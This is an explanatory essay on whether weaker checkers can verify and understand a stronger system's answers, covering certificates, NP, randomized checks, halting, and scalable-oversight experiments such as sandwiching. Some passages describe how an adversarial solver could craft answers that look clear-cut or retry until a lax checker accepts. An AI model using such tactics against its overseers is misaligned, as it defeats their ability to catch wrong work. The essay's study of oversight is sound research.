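# Whether a weaker solver can check and understand a stronger system's outputs

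## What is the difference between solving, checking and understanding?

Solving a problem means producing an answer, and the person or AI system that does this is the *solver*. Checking means deciding whether a given answer is correct, and the person, model or program that does this is the *checker*. Understanding an answer means being able to say why it is right, predict what changes if the problem changes, and reuse its ideas elsewhere. A person or a machine may have one of these abilities without the others, although at school they mostly develop together. For example, a pupil who can do long division can usually also mark a neighbour's work and say something about why the method works.

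An early version of this distinction appears in Plato's *Meno*. As Avigad recounts in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), Socrates grants that true opinions are useful but says they run away unless tied down with an account of the reason why. The distinction became a practical matter in 2026, when AI systems were offering work that most of its readers could not have produced, including claimed proofs of open mathematical problems. Those readers still had to decide whether to accept the work and whether they had learned anything from it.

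### Factoring 8,051

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The slow method, trial division, is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. The search can stop at the square root of the number, here about 90, because two factors cannot both exceed it. Pomerance was sure he could finish these divisions in time, but he suspected there was a clever shortcut and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He started dividing too late and failed to solve the problem.

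A person who factors 8051 by dividing it by each prime in order will fail 22 times before finding that it equals 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know where the two numbers came from. Pomerance remarks that, in factoring generally, anybody can easily check a claim that one number divides another, even if nobody has proved that the method behind the claim always works.

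The multiplication confirms the answer and explains nothing. The clever route does explain something. It starts from the observation that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always splits, by the rule x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), so 8,051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Nor is this a lucky accident of one number. If an odd number is the product of a and b, then

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²,

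and both halves are whole numbers because a and b are odd. Every odd number that has factors is therefore a difference of squares, and looking for the two squares is a factoring method, which goes back to Fermat. A person who has only multiplied 83 by 97 knows none of this, and is no less certain of the answer.

### How the abilities come apart

In everyday life, people can often check answers they could not find themselves. Someone who has never finished a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Similarly, people often recognise a forgotten name as soon as someone else says it.

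Checking without understanding is nearly as common. A cashier holds a banknote under an ultraviolet lamp, sees the right pattern light up and accepts the note, with no idea why the ink glows. Avigad gives an example from mathematics. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are each the sum of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². School algebra proves that this always happens, since (a² + b²)(c² + d²) multiplies out to the same terms as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². A reader can confirm every term and still find the result mysterious. Avigad's second proof explains the result by using an enlarged number system in which −1 has a square root. A sum of two squares measures the size of a number in that system, and the size of a product is the product of the sizes. He quotes Poincaré's observation that most people want to know why the steps of a proof follow in one order rather than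 another, and do not think they have understood the proof until they know.

Checking may sometimes require understanding. A fully formal proof, with every logical step written out, can be extremely long, and a single error makes it invalid. Yet mathematicians judge ordinary proofs, which skip most of those steps, with some success. Avigad argues that they become confident in a proof by understanding it rather than by checking it formally. If he is right, checking is clearly separate from understanding for a multiplication or a sudoku, where a fixed test determines whether the answer is correct, but much less so for an argument with gaps that the reader has to fill.

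A person can also solve a problem without understanding why the answer is right. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. According to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, he calculated the answer correctly but gave a verbal explanation that missed the real reason. His explanation would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem.

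A reader can follow some explanations that they could not have found, such as the solution in the last chapter of a detective novel. Another example is 8,051 = 90² − 7², which takes seconds to follow but which a gifted schoolboy did not find in two minutes. It is debatable how much such a reader understands. Avigad holds that understanding a proof involves seeing a process by which somebody could have discovered it. That is a higher standard than following each step, but a lower one than being able to discover the proof oneself. A reader meets it here by noticing that 8,051 is just under 8,100, which would prompt anyone to try 90².

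In the last case, the person cannot easily tell that anything is missing. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

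People may overestimate their understanding partly because of the question they ask themselves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, and an explanation of short-range radio wouldn't help. Someone who can operate the speaker may then mistake this ability for an understanding of how its parts produce the sound. A fluent explanation from someone else doesn't solve the problem either. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners as particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

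### Testing for understanding

Because the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, we need tests, and the simplest is to ask a person to restate the key idea without the details. For 8,051, a good restatement would be that the number is one square minus another. *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2019) connects understanding a proof with grasping its plan, and cites earlier writers who held that a reader who understands a proof sees its blueprint and does not get lost in its details. The test is weak because people can memorise a summary, and being able to give a reason, as Newton could, does not prove understanding.

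What-if questions are harder to answer by rote. Suppose the number had been 2,041, which is 13 × 157. Would the difference-of-squares method still be quick? Somebody who has learned only the trick will probably say yes, but somebody who understands the formula above can work out that the answer is no. The method tries whole numbers upward from the square root until it reaches the average of the two factors. For 8,051 that average is 90, the first whole number above the square root, so the first attempt succeeds. For 2,041 the average is 85 and the attempts begin at 46, so the method needs forty of them, while trial division by primes reaches 13 on the sixth. The person asking such a question can also often check the answer, here with a few minutes of arithmetic.

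A third test is to set a new problem that the same idea can solve. For example, someone who understands the idea could factor 9,991 by writing it as 100² − 3², which gives 97 × 103. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the everyday example of a car mechanic who understands engines and can therefore make sense of one he has never seen, and foresee how changing one part will affect the others. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) describes a similar test that the novelist Vladimir Nabokov gave his literature students. He had them draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house, which nobody can do by quoting the book.

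Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities make understanding a different kind of thing from knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities are nothing special and that ordinary scientific testing already draws on them. This dispute matters little for the tests, since Khalifa too accepts that understanding involves abilities. A second disagreement matters more, because it concerns how high the standard for understanding should be. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists nearly always believe they understand more than they do. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every explanation is incomplete, and that a scientist who treats explanations as provisional can be aware of their limits. He recommends formal models and preregistration, the practice of recording predictions before collecting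 the data. Heck seems right that partial understanding is not an illusion in a person who knows its limits, and what-if questions are one way to find those limits.

### Soundness, completeness and trust

A checking procedure is *sound* if it rejects every wrong answer and *complete* if it accepts every right one. The cashier's lamp is unsound if a good forgery glows correctly under it, and incomplete if a genuine note that has been through the wash does not. Neither property is useful alone, because a cashier could achieve soundness by refusing all banknotes or completeness by accepting all of them.

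Soundness also depends on what the answer claims. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they have a given product, but not whether they are prime. For example, the claim that the prime factors of 8,091 are 87 and 93 passes the multiplication test because the product is correct, but it is false because 3 divides both numbers. A checker who uses a good test for a slightly different claim can confidently accept wrong answers.

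Checking an answer is different from trusting its source. A traveller who hears from a reliable friend that the next train leaves at 4:15 has not checked the time, but on most accounts still knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also mentions the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to cite any grounds. A farmer who buys the sorted chicks relies on the sorter's record, which comes from earlier checks in which somebody waited for the chicks to grow up and counted the cocks. Relying on a record is reasonable, but it has limits that a direct check does not. No record can form where nobody can check any answer of a certain kind, and a record on easy questions is weak evidence about performance on hard ones.

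Understanding is also harder to get from a trusted source than facts are. Someone can learn from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides, but the philosopher Duncan Pritchard points out that a curious person would still ask how. Simple cases are easier. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once because they already know that traffic delays people.

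### What makes a checker weaker

A checker can be weaker than the solver in several ways. It may be worse at searching, know less, have less time, or have less working memory, which is the capacity to hold several items in mind while reasoning about them.

A checker can be poor at search and still check an answer. Search is hard because there are many candidates, but the checker tests only the one it is given. Pomerance describes a plaque from 1984 with the factors of 2²⁵¹ − 1, a 76-digit number. A Cray supercomputer took 32 hours to find the five factors, but a patient person could multiply them together with a pencil. The checker loses this advantage when the solver claims that there is nothing to find. If a solver reports that 8,053 is prime and provides nothing else, a checker who knows only trial division has to repeat the whole search by trying all 24 primes up to 89.

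Missing knowledge is a more serious problem, since a checker who lacks it may not notice that anything is wrong. Zhang and colleagues imagine a person who cannot tell English from French, watches the AI model Claude deal with French text, and concludes that it understands English. Neither more time nor a notebook would help this observer. The example is about judging a system's understanding, but the same problem arises in judging its answers. A patient who has never heard of a drug interaction will not notice that medical advice leaves out the warning about it. Zhang and colleagues add that people often believe false statements from language models because the models sound confident.

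The longer an answer is, the more the checker's time matters. A product of two numbers is short, but Avigad notes that some computer-generated proofs in combinatorics run to terabytes, and no human will live long enough to read one. Checking a sample is a poor substitute when one bad step invalidates the whole proof, because a reader who finds no fault in a tenth of it has learned little about the rest.

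The evidence on working memory is more indirect. Gaviria and Corredor cite an experiment in which people had to remember a pattern of dots while they solved problems that call for deliberate reasoning. They got 16% right with an easy pattern and 3% with a harder one. The experiment only tested solving, but memory load plausibly impairs checking too, since catching a tempting mistake also takes deliberate reasoning. In Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment, with 255 students, a heavier memory load had no direct effect on how far the students overrated their understanding. A later, exploratory analysis gave weak evidence that students who did poorly on the memory tasks overrated their understanding more.

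A lack of working memory is the easiest of these shortages to fix. Zhang and colleagues allow a person and a notebook to be treated as a single subject that may or may not understand something, and a checker with a notebook can likewise follow a calculation too large to hold in anyone's head. This works when the checker can test the answer one piece at a time, but it works badly when every piece is correct and the mistake lies in how two distant pieces fit together.

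## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors from 8,051 takes a search. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies such gaps by measuring how the work a problem needs grows with its size. For a large family of problems, checking an answer takes little work. For other claims, nobody knows a quick check, and for some, no general check can exist.

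### Short certificates

Suppose a company has six unpaid invoices, for £14, £23, £31, £38, £45 and £57, and a customer sends £109 without saying what it covers. A clerk wants to know whether any group of the invoices adds up to exactly £109. Each invoice is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 groups to try. One of them works, because 14 + 38 + 57 = 109. A clerk who is told only "yes" would still have to search for the group, but one who is given the three invoices can confirm the answer with two additions. The list of invoices is a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check.

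Computer scientists call this puzzle subset sum. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. A certificate counts as short if its length and the time to check it grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. The check must also be complete, meaning that at least one certificate passes when the right answer is yes, and sound, meaning that none passes when the right answer is no.

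Each extra invoice doubles the number of groups but adds at most one addition to the check. With 60 invoices there are about 10¹⁸ groups, and the check takes at most 59 additions. Clever methods need far fewer steps, roughly 2 to the power of half the number of invoices, but that still doubles with every two invoices added. For amounts as small as these, a clerk could also keep a running list of the totals possible so far, though this stops helping when the amounts are very long numbers.

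The definition does not require a short proof for "no" answers. If the customer had sent £100, the answer would have been no, since none of the 64 groups adds up to that total. There would be no list of invoices to check, and the obvious way to confirm the answer would be to go through the groups again. Some "no" answers are easier to confirm. If every invoice were for an even number of pounds and the payment were odd, a single sentence would prove that no group matches. But nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every "no" answer.

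### Is finding really harder?

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can *solve* in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Subset sum is *NP-complete*, so a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

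Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but that the question was still publicly open in late November 2026. They add that even a proof that P equals NP might not give a method fast enough to use. For example, an algorithm whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the problem's length counts as fast in theory but would be far too slow in practice.

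The belief that checking is generally easier than solving is therefore well supported but unproven, and in October 2026 a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was challenged. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a set of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". A setting that works is a certificate, and a checker can confirm it by reading through the list once. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that solving 3-SAT with n switches takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

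On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the claimed algorithm takes about 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps, where the O stands for an unknown constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million switches would be about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every setting. For an algorithm whose time grew as the cube of n, it would be about 60.

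That difference is the main reason the result would not settle P versus NP. Showing that P equals NP through 3-SAT requires an algorithm whose time stays below a fixed power of n, and this one takes far longer. The result would not show that P and NP differ either. The hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. This would happen if 3-SAT takes longer than any fixed power of n but less than 2^(cn).

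The speedup also doesn't carry over to the rest of NP. Translating a subset-sum problem into 3-SAT produces many more switches than there were invoices. If n invoices became n² switches, for example, an algorithm that improved only slightly on 2^(n²) could take far longer than trying all 2ⁿ groups of invoices. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't improve the best methods for subset sum or the travelling-salesman problem.

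The proof has some support, but its correctness is not settled. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it the next day using Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written as code. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an outside examination but wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

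Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote, but he thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had released its own paper, and two other researchers had posted simpler versions of the argument. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* adds that the outside examination was in progress on 19 November and that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another argument against the hypothesis in a preprint dated 25 November. A fatal error looks unlikely with this many people reworking the argument.

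In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each claimed a result in the opposite direction, a proof that one kind of computation is hard. The result concerns VP and VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. For example, if every road on a map has its own symbol, we can multiply the symbols along each possible round trip and add up the products. Both companies claim that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute this sum. Even if the proofs are right, P versus NP stays open, because a program doesn't have to compute the sum to decide whether a cheap round trip exists.

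### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

A checker can sometimes do without a certificate by using randomness. The standard example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the ordinary method produces each entry of the answer from a row of A and a column of B, with n multiplications and n − 1 additions. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices there are a million entries, so the whole job takes about two billion operations. A solver hands over a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. Freivalds' test works as follows:

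1. Flip a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives another column.
3. Multiply A by that column.
4. Multiply C by r, and accept only if the result equals the column from step 3.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the solver returns C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the coins give r = (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), A times that is (41, 93), and C times r is (41, 94). These differ, so the checker rejects C. If the coins give r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the checker accepts C despite the error. The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it exactly when the second coin gives 1, which happens half the time.

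Let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Row i of D times r is then d times the jth coin, plus a sum that depends only on the other coins. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two values of the jth coin can make the total zero. So a single trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. A correct matrix always passes, so the test is complete. It is also sound up to a chance of error that the checker can make arbitrarily small by running more trials.

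Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about six million operations, roughly 1/330 of the two billion needed to multiply two such matrices. Twenty trials take about 120 million operations, or 6% of the two billion, and reduce the chance of accepting a wrong matrix to less than one in a million.

The bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that a hostile solver designed to pass the check. It requires the checker to flip the coins after receiving C, or at least to keep them secret. A solver who knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C undetected.

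Faster multiplication methods have narrowed this gap. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81, and Freivalds' test takes about n². For decades nobody could rule out a method that takes nearly n² steps, which would have made redoing the multiplication about as fast as checking it for large matrices. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a method with exponent 2.25, and on 24 November it claimed a proof that no method has a lower exponent.

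If both claims are right, multiplying takes more work than checking by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n, ignoring constants. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected such a proof to be much easier than P ≠ NP. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) cautions that the Lean check covers only a narrower version of the statement, without division, and that nobody had announced an independent review when the proof appeared.

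### Claims that nothing better exists

In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns home. Anyone can check that a proposed route visits every city and add up its length. Checking that it is the shortest also requires showing that no other route is shorter.

Eurasia Review describes a traveling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597. By June, researchers had established that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so any improvement would save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. On 20 May 2004, fourteen months after Helsgaun found his tour, they proved it was the shortest by raising the lower bound to its length. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

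Nobody knows how to give a short proof of optimality for every map, though nobody has proved that such proofs are impossible. It is easier to prove a lower bound on the length of the best tour. A tour takes one road into each city and one road out, so its length must be at least half the sum of the two shortest roads at each city. A reader can check a bound like this in minutes. It is usually well below the length of the best tour, but it limits how much longer the proposed tour can be than the best one. Eurasia Review recommends that route-planning software report such a bound with its route, so that a dispatcher knows how much improvement might remain.

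Some claims that something does not exist have short certificates. In the earlier example, the checker had to repeat all the divisions to confirm that 8,053 is prime. But in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a certificate that proves it prime without a search for factors. Where nobody has yet found the mathematics for such a certificate, the checker has to repeat the search or trust the solver.

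Algorithms raise the same difficulty. A solver can show that matrices can be multiplied in a certain number of steps by presenting one method. To show that no faster method exists, it must rule out every faster method, including ones nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had expected to accept 2.25 as the best possible exponent simply because the improvements stopped. It had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

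### Programs that may never stop

Some problems cannot be solved in general by any method, fast or slow. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but if it is still going after an hour, it might stop a minute later or never.

Even when a program is only a few lines long, it can be very hard to tell whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program tries positive whole numbers x, y and z, and powers n above 2, and stops if it finds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. It stops only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Mathematicians worked on the theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and until then nobody knew for certain whether this program would run for ever.

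Turing's theorem rules out a method that can decide whether any given program will stop, but it doesn't rule out checking particular programs. A program with no loops or recursion must stop, because it runs out of instructions. A checker that accepts only such programs is sound, because it never accepts one that runs forever. It is also incomplete, because it rejects many programs that contain loops but still stop.

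### Requests without a specification

Unlike these examples, most of what people ask of one another comes without an exact definition of a right answer. If a manager asks for a leaving party that a colleague will enjoy, there is no formula to test the plan against. The manager can check that the room is free and the cost is within budget, and still approve a surprise party without realizing that the colleague hates surprises.

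When a request is turned into a specification, someone must check both that the answer meets the specification and that the specification captures the request. A certificate can help with the first check, but the second requires comparing the specification with what somebody wants, which they may not have fully worked out. For example, a van's route may be the shortest on the map and still fail because a road is closed or a customer is out until noon. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, point out that even formally defining what counts as safe can be hard for complex tasks.

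The problem occurs even in mathematics, where statements can be completely exact. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a proof that OpenAI released as a paper with an accompanying Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did contain a real solution, but checking that code would not have verified the paper's argument.

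Seeing an answer can help people discover what they want. Someone who can't describe the kitchen they want may know at once that a plan has the sink in the wrong place. Looking at a plan is less helpful for finding faults that show only after a year of cooking.

### Is verification easier in general?

People who hope to delegate research to AI systems often argue that they can check the results because verification is easier than generation. John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), replies that this isn't true in general. He points out that it's easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but impossible to write a checker that decides for every program whether it halts.

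Prime numbers are a less extreme case. A person can quickly choose two large primes and multiply them, but someone given only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Neither example contradicts the account of NP, because in both the checker receives an answer without the reasons for it. If the person also hands over the two primes, the stranger can multiply them and confirm that each is prime. If a program comes with a proof that it halts, the checker only has to check the proof. Wentworth's point is about answers given without such support. He thinks checking gets hard when the checker must be ready for any input, especially one chosen by an adversary. He adds that everyday experience misleads people about this, because they tend to buy goods and services whose quality they can judge.

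Critics have replied that a checker can reject borderline cases and ask again. Suppose someone orders a fence at least two metres high and gets one that is 2.0000001 metres high. Checking that it is high enough would take a precise instrument and perhaps an agreement on where the ground begins. The customer can avoid both by asking for a higher fence. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

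This works well with an honest solver, since the doubtful answers look doubtful. An adversarial solver will instead look for a bad answer that seems clear-cut, such as a fence two and a half metres high on rotten posts. Whether the method still works then depends on how the checker decides what is clear. If the checker accepts only programs with no loops and no part that calls itself, the solver can't get a program that runs for ever past it, because there is a proof that every program meeting this rule stops. If the checker instead accepts programs that look simple to it, the solver can search for ones that look simple but aren't.

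Asking again can even help an adversary. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the adversary's bad answers, and the adversary can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. By contrast, a checker that runs twenty fresh trials of Freivalds' test on each submission has less than a 0.1% chance of accepting any of a thousand wrong matrices.

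Another reply is that people who want a program that halts write one they know will halt, rather than picking one at random from all possible programs, so the difficult cases in Turing's theorem never come up. This explains why programmers can deliver working programs even though no general checker exists. But the reply fails against an adversary, who chooses which cases to submit and has no reason to avoid the difficult ones.

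The checker can require the solver to explain why the program halts, as well as supply the program. A solver who knows that a program halts usually knows why, and can write the reason down as a certificate. This helps only if the solver can put the reason in a form the checker can follow. A chicken-sexer can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how, and an AI system whose skill comes from training may also be unable to give reasons for its answers.

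The critics also point out that the checker need not find every flaw alone. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed to it. Such a pointer is a *witness of error*, a small piece of evidence that an answer is wrong and that can be checked separately. For instance, the equation 87 = 3 × 29 refutes the claim that 87 is prime. A witness can show that even an adversary's answer is wrong, as long as somebody finds it and is willing to report it.

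But a series of repaired faults does not show that no faults remain. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice a flaw too subtle for them to confirm, so the scarcity of known examples is weak evidence that there are few. He seems right that checking an adversary's answer without supporting proof can be harder than producing a good answer. The critics have a strong case when the checker can insist on a certificate or a rule that comes with a proof. In some delegated research the checker can't get either, and the outcome may then depend on whether the checker can do better by questioning the solver.

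### Accurate, trusted and still incomplete

Could people avoid checking altogether by building an AI system that never makes a false claim, and then relying on it? Panigrahy and Sharan prove that such a system must fail on some problems that the people relying on it can solve. The proof depends on how they define three terms:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer.
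- A group of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate, whether or not it is.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no accurate, trusted system can have human-level reasoning. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that judges whether programs always halt. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G halts, G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", G stops at once.

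If A output that G halts, G would loop forever and the output would be false. An accurate A therefore never outputs this, so G halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short argument and conclude that G halts, even though A can never report it.

This version assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. For the general case, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that doesn't run A. It takes a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that P halts, the new program runs P on that same input and changes the result. Otherwise, it returns zero. Since an accurate A gives that verdict only for programs that halt, the new program always halts too. But A can never give that verdict for the new program, because if the new program were then run on its own code and the record of the verdict, its output would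 have to differ from itself.

A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could reach the same conclusion about G as a human reader, so the theorem does not show that human minds can do what no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan make a narrower claim than J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who did draw that conclusion from related theorems by Kurt Gödel. A central objection to Lucas and Penrose's argument is that people can't be certain of their own soundness either.

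The theorem also doesn't imply that accurate systems are weak at ordinary work. The program G is constructed only to contradict A, and A could decline to judge it while outperforming every human programmer on the programs that people actually use. According to the paper, looser definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning may be compatible and still useful. But loosening accuracy alone is not always enough. The paper also reports a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, where accuracy means only that, for example, about 70% of the programs rated 70% likely to halt do halt.

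The human's advantage also depends entirely on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, it may output that G halts, and G will then run forever. People who trusted A would have a proof that G halts, but its conclusion would be false.

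## How well do people and models judge answers they could not have produced?

A certificate can make a difficult answer easy to check, but most answers come without one. Only experiments can show how well a weaker checker tells right answers from wrong ones in those cases. Researchers need answers that somebody else has already graded, and they need to compare the checker's results with guessing. They also need to count how many wrong answers the checker catches, because a checker that approves everything accepts every right answer (it is complete) but also every wrong one (it is not sound).

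### Students reading proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates majoring in mathematics or secondary mathematics education to judge four short arguments written by other students. Each argument was meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n (the theorem as Weber (2008) states it), but only one was a proof.

The theorem has a short proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. The squares are 9k² + 6k + 1 and 9k² + 12k + 4, which both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So n² can only be a multiple of 3 if n is. A careless reader might also accept a proof of the converse, which starts with n = 3k and correctly finds that n² = 9k² is a multiple of 3.

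A third argument is harder to judge: if n × n is a multiple of 3, one of the two factors must be, and both factors are n, so n is a multiple of 3. This is correct, but only because 3 is prime. The same reasoning fails for 4, which divides 2 × 2 without dividing 2. The reader has to notice that the writer didn't mention that 3 is prime and decide whether that omission is acceptable.

The eight students judged the arguments no better than chance. Selden and Selden found that they tended to focus on surface features. For example, one argument had mistakes in unnecessary passages, and some students thought these mistakes were important. The study collected only 32 verdicts, too few for a precise error rate, but the failure is notable because other undergraduates, not a stronger solver, wrote the arguments.

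Selden and Selden point out that checking a proof usually takes fewer well-timed ideas than constructing one, but that the reader often has to construct small proofs to fill the gaps. They also report, from their own experience rather than a measurement, that mathematicians who disagree about a proof expand it together until they agree that it works or find a mistake that nobody can fix.

### Experts' questions and a search engine

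GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field chose the right answer 34% of the time, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised a flaw or an error of their own.

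Each question had four options, so the non-experts only needed to recognise the right answer, and guessing would have given them 25%. They scored 34%. If they recognised some answers and guessed the rest, they recognised about 12%, so half an hour with a search engine did little to make up for their lack of expertise.

The question writers deliberately made this test hard for outsiders, and the options came without reasons. A solver who had to justify a choice would have given the non-experts more to check, though a dishonest one would also have had more room to mislead them. The experts' scores show that specialists can be wrong too.

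### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts, who can question the system, try to get expert-quality results from it without expert help, and experts grade the outcome at the end. This imitates the position everyone would be in with a system stronger than any expert, except that here experts can identify the non-experts' mistakes.

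Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws mostly on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without any outside help. The researchers used an existing answer key instead of the expert graders.

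| Percentage of right answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored about ten percentage points above its best score, so they were not just copying its answers. They learned to trust its statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and checked whether it appeared in the text.

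Part of the improvement may have come from information rather than judgement, since the participants working alone couldn't search the web. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant in each group. Those two scored 84% and 89% alone, so they were not weaker than the assistant, but leaving them out reduced each group to four. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. This probably taught them little, as their accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first and second halves of the work.

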